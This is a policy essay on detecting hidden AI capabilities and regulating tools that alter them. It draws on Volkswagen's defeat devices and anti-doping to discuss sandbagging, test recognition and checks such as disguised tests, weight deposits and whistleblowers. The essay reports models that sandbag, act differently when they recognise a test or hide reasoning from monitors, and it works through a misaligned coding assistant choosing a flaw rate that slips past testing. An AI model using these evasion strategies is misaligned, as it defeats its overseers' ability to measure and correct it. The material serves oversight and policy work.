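A laboratory can miss a capability because its token budget was too small or a task was faulty, and more effort usually fixes that. More effort may not help if the model or its developer is hiding the capability. A model that fails a test because it recognises the test may keep failing however often the test is repeated, and a developer can submit a weaker model every time. The laboratory therefore needs checks designed to detect masking. Car regulators and anti-doping agencies have both had to develop such checks.

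### Masking by developers and by models

When a developer masks a capability, people have decided to do it, and there are probably messages and files about the decision and colleagues who know of it. A model may mask a capability without anybody at the company intending or noticing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The researchers wanted to avoid fast copiers, so they checked copying rates during particular episodes. The programs evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time, although nobody had programmed them to cheat.

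| Kind of masking | Signs it may leave | Checks that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submits a special test version | The model that customers use does better or worse than the tested one | Running the same tasks on both; matching the fingerprint of the weights |
| The developer discloses selectively | Missing test runs; records that stop before a decision | Registering every test in advance; reading the raw records |
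| The developer hides a model | Computing power that nobody can account for; staff using an undeclared tool | Compute accounting; interviews; whistleblowers |
| The model sandbags | An odd gap between related abilities; a score that jumps after very little training | Brief training on the task; study of the model's internal activity |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Different results on obvious and disguised versions of one task | Testing both versions; monitoring ordinary use |

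These kinds can overlap, as when a developer trains a model to sandbag. The training records may then reveal the sandbagging even if the model's answers don't. But a determined company is hard to catch. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. That level isn't yet feasible.

A company can also mask a problem without building a special version of anything. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up. The library looked clean to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking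 its advertisers systematically.

A company that can see the auditor's questions may need to falsify very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who compares how often a program approves people from two groups. If the true gap between the approval rates is *d*, the permitted gap is *ε*, and the smaller group has *n* people in the sample, the company has to change at least (*d* − *ε*)*n* answers. With 400 people split equally and a gap one percentage point over the limit, the minimum is 0.01 × 200, or two answers.

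The auditor can include some questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company changes *m* of *N* answers and can't tell which *k* questions the auditor can check, the auditor's chance of catching it is about 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With two changes in 400 answers and 20 known questions, the chance is only about 10%. Detection is more likely for the intrusion entry, because Heron's maker would have to falsify 5 of 20 results to turn a score of 9 into 4. If the laboratory already knew the true results on four of the networks, it would have about a 68% chance of noticing.

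Godinot and colleagues propose making the developer answer many more questions than the auditor needs, then using cryptography to let the auditor retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which ones. The developer would have to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing. This works well for questions that are easy to produce and needn't stay secret, but less well for the intrusion entry, because the regulator would have to build hundreds of networks and show them all to the developer. A laboratory that runs the weights itself doesn't need the technique, since the developer has no chance to change the answers.

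### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

American regulators used to approve diesel cars based largely on a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what three diesel cars emitted on real roads. The group expected to show that American diesels were clean. The engineers fitted each car with a portable analyser and drove it through cities, along motorways and over hills. They drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

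In a California government laboratory, a Volkswagen Passat and a Volkswagen Jetta both met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. After the engineers published them in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update. California tested updated cars in May 2015 and found they still emitted too much. State and federal regulators then made clear that they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. In August, a Volkswagen employee told California officials about the cheating, against his superiors' instructions,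 and the company admitted it on 3 September. The cars' software detected the official test and ran the emission controls properly only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The company took 16 months to admit what it had done after outsiders published good evidence, and it gave in when regulators withheld approval and it was about to lose a year's sales. An AI regulator would probably need the same power to withhold approval until a developer explained a discrepancy.

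Both the United States and the European Union changed their tests. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars in conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet, without telling them which ones. The EU had been working on road tests since 2011 and began requiring them for new models in September 2017. It initially let diesels emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and lowered this to 1.5 times the limit for new models from 2020. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

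The American approach makes tests harder to anticipate, while the European approach makes them more like ordinary driving. An AI laboratory needs both, because a model might recognise an unfamiliar test as artificial, and a developer that knew the details of a realistic test might prepare for it.

### What anti-doping does about clean samples

Anti-doping agencies assume that some clean samples come from athletes who dope. One response is to ban masking agents. An athlete whose sample contains a diuretic, which can dilute urine, may face a case even if the sample contains no other banned substance. Some asthma drugs are legal up to a limit, but an athlete with a medical exemption for a diuretic needs a second exemption if one of those drugs also shows up, because the diuretic makes the measured amount unreliable. A list of prohibited AI capabilities could similarly ban any component that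 a developer builds to recognise tests, whether or not the laboratory finds what the component was hiding.

The rules also ban tampering with or swapping samples. In *The Anti-Doping Dilemma*, Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker describe how players on Georgia's national rugby team swapped urine samples to conceal drug use before the 2023 World Cup. A four-year investigation led to sanctions against six players and the team doctor. Better urine analysis would not have caught the players because the urine came from someone else.

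Agencies can also store samples for up to ten years and test them again with better methods. The International Testing Agency reanalysed about 2,700 samples from the 2012 London Olympics. By the time it finished in 2022, it had found 73 further violations, and athletes had lost 31 medals. Many of the new cases involved steroids that improved methods could detect for much longer after use.

Some drugs leave the body too quickly for any later test of the same sample to help. Patel and colleagues note that erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, can sometimes clear from blood and urine within hours. Agencies therefore also look for its effects with the athlete biological passport, a record of the same athlete's blood or urine values over several years. One of the blood measures is

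score = haemoglobin − 60 × √(percentage of young red cells)

where haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is in grams per litre. An athlete with 150 grams per litre and 1% young cells scores 90. If the body has too many red cells after doping, it makes fewer new ones, so haemoglobin might be 165 and the share of young cells 0.4%, which gives a score of 127. A statistical program calculates what range to expect from this particular athlete. If a value falls outside it, experts consider other explanations, such as illness or altitude, before they conclude that the athlete probably doped. Patel and colleagues point out that the passport works only if agencies test the athlete consistently over a long period.

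### How much doping do the tests miss?

Few positive tests can mean that few athletes dope or that the tests miss most of those who do. To find out which, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. They published the results in 2018.

The survey protected athletes who admitted doping. Each athlete thought of a birthday that the researchers didn't know. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether he or she had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody who read a "yes" could tell which question it answered. About two thirds of athletes would get the doping question, and half of the others would say yes, so if *y* is the overall share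 of yes answers, the share who doped is

*d* = (*y* − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

For example, if 46% of athletes answer yes, about 44% have doped. Ulrich and colleagues estimated 43.6% at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. Doping tests at the two events were positive for 0.5% and 3.6% of athletes.

The two sets of figures measure different things, because the survey covered a whole year and tests can detect some drugs only soon after use. Critics also doubt the survey estimates. Andrea Petróczi and colleagues argued in 2022 that another indirect method used at the same events gave much lower figures. Careless answers could also push an estimate up. If 20% of athletes had doped but 30% of respondents ignored the instructions and answered at random, the formula would give 29%. Ulrich and colleagues tested many such scenarios and thought it unlikely that they had overestimated. A separate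 estimate from passport data, which covered only blood doping, was about 18% for endurance athletes at the Daegu championships. The exact rate remains disputed, but all these estimates are far above the rate of positive tests.

An AI regulator can estimate how often its laboratories miss hidden capabilities by checking how many of the planted ones they find in proficiency tests. If laboratories find half of the planted capabilities, and find a listed capability in 3 of 40 commercial models, about 6 of the 40 may actually have one. This estimate will be too low if real masking is harder to detect than the masking in the tests.

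### Evidence that models recognise tests

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% of cases during an OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw a larger rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% over its training. The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show which company's model was more aware.

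Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks that the task looks like a test. But a model may distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal activity into text. The method found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of a test involving destructive coding tasks, and less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

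Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use, rather than relying on remarks the models volunteered. Of these transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model in each family did best. The researchers included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute.

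This method has its own errors. A question that brings out the ability well in one model can work no better than chance in another, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model. Every model they tried also rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than the others, which could distort comparisons between models. Even with corrections, the experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on that recognition.

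Findings differ on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, in the OpenAI and Apollo work, covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites an experiment on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. Other studies found effects that varied in size and direction between models. These experiments mostly measure whether models behave safely, so they don't show how often models hide capabilities.

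The problem has nevertheless begun to affect evaluators' work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that Anthropic responded to that model's increased awareness of testing with an internal pilot and with simulated environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. The results looked good, but thezvi wasn't sure this counted as mitigation.

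Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning, and that it could sandbag without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it gave the model such instructions, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. The result is evidence only that Astra can hide underperformance when told to. But a malicious developer could give that instruction, so a laboratory shouldn't treat a clean chain of thought as proof that a model did its best.

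### The auditing game on sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners tested how well auditors can catch sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. It trained some to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that these models had the hidden ability. The others didn't underperform but had harmless oddities that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them.

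The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

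Examining internal activity worked better than reading transcripts, although the oddities caused false alarms. Brief training on the test itself worked best. One correctly answered test question was enough to restore every sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so the blue team couldn't treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging. Training on different tasks, or training models not to refuse, didn't work.

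That flaw matters less to a regulator with a capability list, which mainly needs to know what the model can do and can determine later whether it was holding back. If one example enables a model to break into company networks, an attacker could probably supply that example too. The intrusion entry currently bars testers from training a model on hacking lessons, but the regulator could allow a small, fixed number of examples and have the laboratory report the scores before and after. The blue team could use up to sixteen examples.

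Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models may have been easier to restore than a model that began underperforming on its own. All their sandbagging models came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers. The game involved too few models and auditors to estimate how often the methods would succeed. The training method also requires someone to produce a correct example, which is dangerous for a nerve agent and may be impossible for a weapon nobody has invented.

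### When a model behaves strategically

Kovařík and colleagues argue that developers should design tests on the assumption that an AI system might adjust its behaviour to pass them, unless they have good evidence that it can't. A system can do this without desires or consciousness, as Volkswagen's software did. They also argue that game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, can reveal weak assumptions in a claim that a system is safe.

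They illustrate this with an AI coding assistant that the developer runs on 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it aims to insert security flaws into the code. The developer will release the assistant only if the tests reveal no deliberate flaw.

Suppose a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw 1% of the time, whether or not it is being tested. The chance that it passes all 1,000 tests is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence against this behaviour. But if the assistant can always recognise a test, it can write good code in all 1,000 tests and insert flaws after release, so a clean result is no evidence of what it will do then.

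Suppose instead that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use. It must then choose one probability *p* of inserting a flaw, and it gains nothing if the developer doesn't release it. If it values only the number of flaws it inserts after release, it maximises

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> × 10,000*p*

The best value of *p* for the assistant is 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws instead of the 100 it would insert at a rate of 1%. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would lower *p* and still have about a 37% chance of passing, but it would insert only about one flaw. More tests would therefore limit the damage without making detection more likely.

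When an assistant can only sometimes tell tests from real use, the effect on an audit depends on where the telltale signs appear. If real use often contains clear signs that it is real, the assistant can behave well whenever it doesn't see one, and more tests won't expose it. If the signs appear mainly in tests, the assistant's best chance to misbehave is on a task without them, but some of those tasks will also be tests, so testing can expose it. A laboratory should therefore worry especially about features of real work that its tests never reproduce, such as months of genuine company email.

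Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge several opposing views. Some people would wait for more evidence that models scheme, but successful scheming might leave no visible evidence, and countermeasures take time to develop. Others expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or that researchers will detect deception by studying models' internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues regard both as guesses about future methods, and note that a model might also learn to deceive tools that examine its internals. Others think tests will fail completely for vastly superhuman systems and give a false sense of safety until then, but Kovařík and colleagues don't think the evidence settles this.

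The example is deliberately simple and concerns what a model tends to do. In a test for a prohibited capability, the argument gives reason to doubt a passing result, but not a result showing that the model has the capability.

### A limit on audits by questioning

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what an auditor can learn by asking questions. In the paper's model, an auditor sends cases to a company's yes-or-no program, such as one that approves loans, and can choose each case based on earlier answers. The company may then replace the program, but the new one must give the same answers to the cases already tried, because the auditor could send them again. The audit is manipulation-proof if no permitted replacement could change the measured property, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups, by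 more than a set tolerance.

Even if the auditor knows what family of programs the company uses, no way of choosing the questions gives a better guarantee than choosing them at random when that family is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. Suppose one group has 500 possible applicants and the auditor tries 100 of them. The company can still choose any answer for the other 400, so the group's approval rate could be anywhere within a range of 80 percentage points, whichever 100 the auditor picked. Godinot and colleagues also found in experiments that more flexible models were harder to audit robustly.

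The proof covers fairness audits of yes-or-no programs, not tests of dangerous capabilities. A language model's answers to similar questions are also usually related, so the worst case may be too pessimistic for an ordinary model. But a company trying to deceive an auditor could train a large model to answer particular questions differently from all others. Clever questions therefore can't fully replace access to the model. If a regulator records a fingerprint of the weights and can check that the company is using them, the company can no longer switch programs after the audit.

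### Comparing tested with deployed behaviour

The closest AI equivalent of driving the Passat to Seattle is to measure the same behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as a behaviour's rate in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model behaves covertly in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points lower in tests than in use, the estimated rate in use is 25%, which exceeds the limit.

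Averaging a model's scores on obvious and disguised tests hides any difference between them. Heron broke into 4 of the 20 obvious test networks and 9 of the 20 disguised ones, an average of 6.5. A model that broke into 6 or 7 of each would have about the same average but show no sign of masking. The laboratory should therefore report the two scores separately, and the regulator should act on the higher one.

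An auditor needs a second source of evidence if the developer controls the test connection. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who can query only a special audit connection can't detect a manipulation that meets the required score. The auditor might be testing a model that no customer uses. A laboratory can get the second source by buying ordinary customer accounts under names the developer won't recognise.

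This comparison works well for common tasks such as writing code, but less well for prohibited capabilities, because a laboratory can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it performs better than it did in testing. The regulator can instead require developers to search records of ordinary use for signs of a listed capability, while protecting customers' privacy. Few customers will have asked a model to break into a computer system, though, so finding no signs of that capability would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

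### Keeping weights for later tests

A regulator could require developers to deposit the weights of every tested model for ten years, as anti-doping agencies store urine samples. If the regulator later discovers a new sign of sandbagging, it can check every deposited model for it. Weights don't run out or deteriorate as urine can, so a laboratory can test them any number of times. An old model also can't have learned in training about tests invented later.

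A positive result from retesting an old model needs more careful interpretation than one from retesting an athlete's sample. A steroid that a laboratory finds in 2022 in a urine sample from 2012 was there in 2012, but an old model might reach the threshold only because laboratories have since developed better software for running it, even though nobody hid anything at the time. In that case, the regulator should restrict the model if anyone still uses it, but punish the developer only if the records show deliberate masking.

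Delay also does more harm than in sport, where officials can take back a medal. Nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or recall published weights. Retesting still helps to deter developers and to decide how closely to examine a model's successors. An archive of dangerous models would attract thieves, so the regulator might leave the encrypted files with the developer and keep part of the key.

### Implausible gaps in a model's abilities

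As in the biological passport, testers can compare a model with its own history and with its other abilities. Suppose an intrusion takes eight steps, and Heron succeeds at each one 70% of the time when the laboratory tests the steps separately. If the steps are independent, Heron should complete an intrusion in about 6% of attempts (0.7<sup>8</sup>). Given ten attempts at each of the 20 networks, it should enter about 9 of them. A score of 4 or lower would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the testers would have good reason to try disguising the networks.

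*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops the related idea that an auditor can detect manipulation by knowing in advance what honest answers probably look like. Godinot and colleagues note that this works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. A developer that knew the formula for Heron could make the model fail at the single steps too. The regulator should therefore disclose that laboratories look for gaps but keep the calculations secret.

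Gaps can also have innocent causes. A model may manage each of eight steps but fail to complete them in a row, because the sequence takes planning that no single step requires. A responsible developer may have removed dangerous biology from the training data, leaving the model good at chemistry but poor at virology. A new model can differ from its predecessor far more than an athlete's blood changes in a year, although checkpoints can give the laboratory a more continuous record. An unexpected gap should trigger deeper testing rather than a penalty, much as experts review an unusual passport.

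### Whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal what laboratory tests miss. In 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. When Russian authorities handed over their own copy in 2019, WADA compared the two and found that somebody had deleted or altered evidence of doping. Patel and colleagues report that the investigation based on this data ended in April 2026 with 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports.

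An engineer at an AI company might know that the laboratory received a special version of the model, or that the company had a stronger model it hadn't declared. The regulator could check the claim against the deposited weights and the company's computing records instead of relying on one person's word. Whistleblowing is a better check on developers than on models, because employees can't report a model's sandbagging if they haven't noticed it.

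California already protects some safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A regulator with a capability list should extend that protection to anyone who reports masking, including contractors and the engineers who prepare models for testing, because they are most likely to know about it.

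## Restricting tools that alter capabilities

A model can pass an honest test and gain a listed capability a week later if someone modifies it. Customers, start-ups and hobbyists routinely modify finished models, mostly for harmless reasons. The regulator has to decide which modifications require a new test, and whether to restrict any of the software and services people use to make them.

### How a pass can lapse

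Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or bring out one that it was withholding. Removing safeguards lets every user reach the skills the model already has. Extra software can let a model do what it couldn't do alone, for example by connecting it to a web browser or dividing a long job among several copies. More computing power lets it work longer on each problem.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the size of such gains using other researchers' results. It expresses each one as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 5 means that a model without the improvement would need five times as much computing power in training to perform as well. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other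 tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had been trained with about 20 times as much computing power.

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a leading model. However, some improvements made a model much more expensive to run. One method, which generated 100 candidate answers and submitted the best, multiplied the running cost by 200.

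These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 or earlier, Davidson and colleagues didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, and a gain on one kind of task often doesn't carry over to others. A larger token budget alone produced the more recent gain in hacking that the UK's AI Security Institute measured, from two-hour tasks to 14-hour ones.

Even a modest improvement can move a model across a threshold. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each attempt. With ten attempts at each of 20 networks, it will break into between 3 and 4 networks on average, below the intrusion entry's threshold of 5. If new software raises the chance to 5%, the average rises to about 8. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for such gains with a "safety buffer" below the dangerous level, though Anthropic had trouble deciding how large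 its buffer should be.

### Requiring a new test after a material change

The broadest rule would require a new test after any material change, no matter who makes it or what tool they use. It would leave the tools legal, so researchers could keep using them. The difficulty is deciding which changes are material.

The European Commission had to settle a similar question for the AI Act, because a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the legal provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's own threshold, which is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the riskiest models.

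A company can check whether this rule applies before it starts work, but the rule would be a poor trigger for retesting. Someone modifying a model that cost $50 million to train could use almost $17 million of computing power before becoming its provider. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied would typically have cost less than $500,000. The rule also doesn't cover new software or larger token budgets, which involve no training.

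For a capability list, the trigger should depend on the likely effect of the change. A full retest could follow:

- training on material related to a listed capability, however little computing power it uses
- any change that weakens the model's refusals, if the conditions of its approval depend on them
- connection to a powerful tool that the laboratory didn't test
- a large increase in the number of tokens the model can use.

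A hospital that fine-tunes Heron on radiology reports would normally need only a short automated test to check that the training hadn't accidentally weakened Heron's refusals. Fully testing every modification would be unaffordable. If customers modified a popular model 10,000 times a year and each test cost $1 million, the price of a moderately deep audit, the total would be $10 billion. Running only the automated intrusion test on each modification, at about $2,000 in tokens, would cost $20 million. ControlAI's proposal to approve minor changes automatically would need a screening test of this kind.

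The regulator should compare each version with the last one a laboratory fully tested, not with the version just before it. Otherwise, if a rise of two networks triggered a retest, a company could raise a model's score from 2 to 7 one network at a time and never have to submit it.

A retesting rule depends on people reporting what they have changed. A company with a reputation to protect will probably report changes, but a criminal won't, which is the main argument for also regulating the tools.

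### Duties on fine-tuning services and licences for tools

Many customers fine-tune a model without having access to its weights. They upload examples to a service, which trains the model and runs the altered version on its own computers. The service can inspect the examples, test the altered model and refuse to run it if it has a prohibited capability. A regulator could require services to do all three and to record who ordered each modification. The regulator would have far fewer services to inspect than customers.

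The service should rely mainly on testing the altered model, because inspecting the examples wouldn't be enough. In the auditing game on sandbagging, training a model on one correctly answered question restored its full performance, so a small and innocent-looking set of examples may have a large effect. Testing would also protect privacy better, since a hospital's examples may contain patients' records. The duties may push some customers to download an open model and train it on rented computers instead. The regulator would find it harder to put the same duties on the companies that rent out the computers, because they usually can't see what their customers are training.

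Licensing gives the regulator more control by letting it decide who may offer or buy a tool. Drug laws work this way for dangerous substances that doctors and researchers need. Independent laboratories similarly need restricted tools, because they have to remove a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities. A ban meant to protect these audits would therefore stop them unless it allowed licences or exemptions.

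However, the regulator can inspect a licensed service much more easily than it can control a program that anyone can copy. Licensing also covers too many companies if the definition of the tool is too broad. The same fine-tuning software can improve radiology reports and remove refusals, so a licence for all of it would cover nearly every company that adapts a model. It would be better to license only services and programs that specialise in removing safeguards or restoring listed capabilities.

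### Banning tools by their purpose

The law can also ban a tool because of what it is mainly for. The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids supplying a tool for getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works if the maker designed it primarily for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. The Act does not prohibit possessing such a tool.

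The start-up that advertised a service for stripping safeguards would break such a rule through its advertising alone. If it renamed the service "model personalisation", the regulator could still look at how the service was designed and what customers used it for. General fine-tuning software would stay legal because it has many other uses. Tools with mixed uses would be harder to judge, such as a program bought both by security firms to test their defences and by criminals to attack those defences.

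The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a purpose-based ban for AI. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover both the weights of a fine-tuned model and a website that runs it. The EU's 2026 bans on similar systems don't cover possession alone. A Home Office factsheet on the Act explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. It says the offence is aimed at these people, not at the developers of the ordinary models. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the Act also bans "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people.

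People have a defence if they received a generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. The law also protects police work, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom. Other testers need permission, and the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the power also covers testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. On 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the image-generator offence as not in force.

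### What happened to the American ban on defeat devices

The Clean Air Act forbids making, selling or installing parts that defeat a vehicle's emissions controls. People buy them anyway, because removing the controls can increase power and improve mileage. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* cites a 2020 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that the controls had been removed from about 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade.

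The EPA made these devices an enforcement priority from financial year 2020 through 2023. It completed 189 cases with over $61 million in penalties, an average of about $320,000 per case, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Only 17 of the cases were criminal.

In January 2026, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over tampering with vehicles' diagnostic software and bring no more, on the untested theory that such tampering is only a civil offence. CBS News saw an internal EPA memo in which the agency's career lawyers disagreed. In March, a court ended the criminal probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026). President Trump then pardoned nine people in July. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel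 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes one business that had taken in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling trucks' monitoring software, for up to $4,500 a truck. The owner had been sentenced to four months in prison and fined $25,000, less than 1% of that revenue.

The ban remains law, and the Justice Department says it will continue to bring civil cases. Many states have their own bans, and some are increasing enforcement. A later administration could also prosecute violations committed now, because the time limit for charges is five years.

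A company that strips safeguards from AI models over the internet would resemble the remote truck business. It could serve customers nationwide, and a fine well below its revenue would be a minor expense. An AI law should therefore tie the penalty to revenue, and it should state that the offence covers software to avoid a dispute like the one over truck diagnostics. Even then, a later government could decide not to prosecute.

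### Should possession be an offence?

In sport, WADA prohibits methods as well as substances. German Sport University Cologne's *Doping Lists* sets out three classes of prohibited methods: manipulation of blood, chemical and physical manipulation, and gene and cell doping. Under the Code, an athlete who uses or tries to use one of these methods commits a violation even if it doesn't work. An AI rule could similarly punish an attempt to remove safeguards from a listed model, even if the altered model still refused every request.

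The Code bans possession unless there is an acceptable justification. WADA explains that a team doctor may carry a banned drug for emergencies, but an athlete can't usually justify having one by saying it was for a friend. The ban on trafficking covers a wider group, including officials and employees of sports bodies.

| Rule | Making or supplying the tool | Possession | Exceptions relevant to testers | Status in late 2026 |
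|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping | Trafficking is a violation | A violation for athletes and support staff | Medical exemption or another acceptable justification | In force; revised Code from January 2027 |
| US emissions controls | Illegal, as is installing it | Not named in the ban | None comparable to the UK testing defence | In force, but the federal government has stopped criminal prosecutions |
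| US copy protection | Illegal if it meets one of three tests | Legal | Some for security testing and encryption research | In force |
| UK abuse-image generators | A crime | A crime | Ministers may authorise testers | Enacted, but not in force on 25 August |

Sport can ban possession of doping substances partly because athletes and coaches accept the rules as a condition of taking part. A developer can write similar terms into its customers' contracts, but those terms don't bind someone who gets a stolen copy of the model. A criminal law would apply to that person, but it would also have to apply to researchers and people who are just curious.

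Punishing use but not possession would avoid most of that problem. Police wouldn't need to search private computers for forbidden programs, and a researcher could study a tool without asking permission. But the authorities could usually act only after somebody had used the tool.

A possession offence makes most sense when hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own the tool, as with software for producing images of child abuse. Few AI tools fit that description. For a tool that removes safeguards, the law could instead punish selling it without a licence or using it to get a listed capability without permission. It could reserve the possession offence for models or tools adapted specifically for a capability in the banned grade.

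### Limiting AI systems that develop AI

An AI system that can do AI research is itself a tool for altering capabilities. It can write better software for running a model, prepare training examples or help build the next model. A regulator could test each new version, but testing might fall behind if AI research became much faster.

To slow this down, California's November 2026 report proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and allowing the state to limit the use of AI to design AI. According to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, companies would report every quarter on how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share going to AI systems that do AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governor Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024.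 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) links his change of position to public alarm over the technology.

None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised stronger AI rules. When he welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdowns, but not the cap. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. An urgent law could apply at once but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law from a special session would need only a simple majority and could apply about three months after the session ended.

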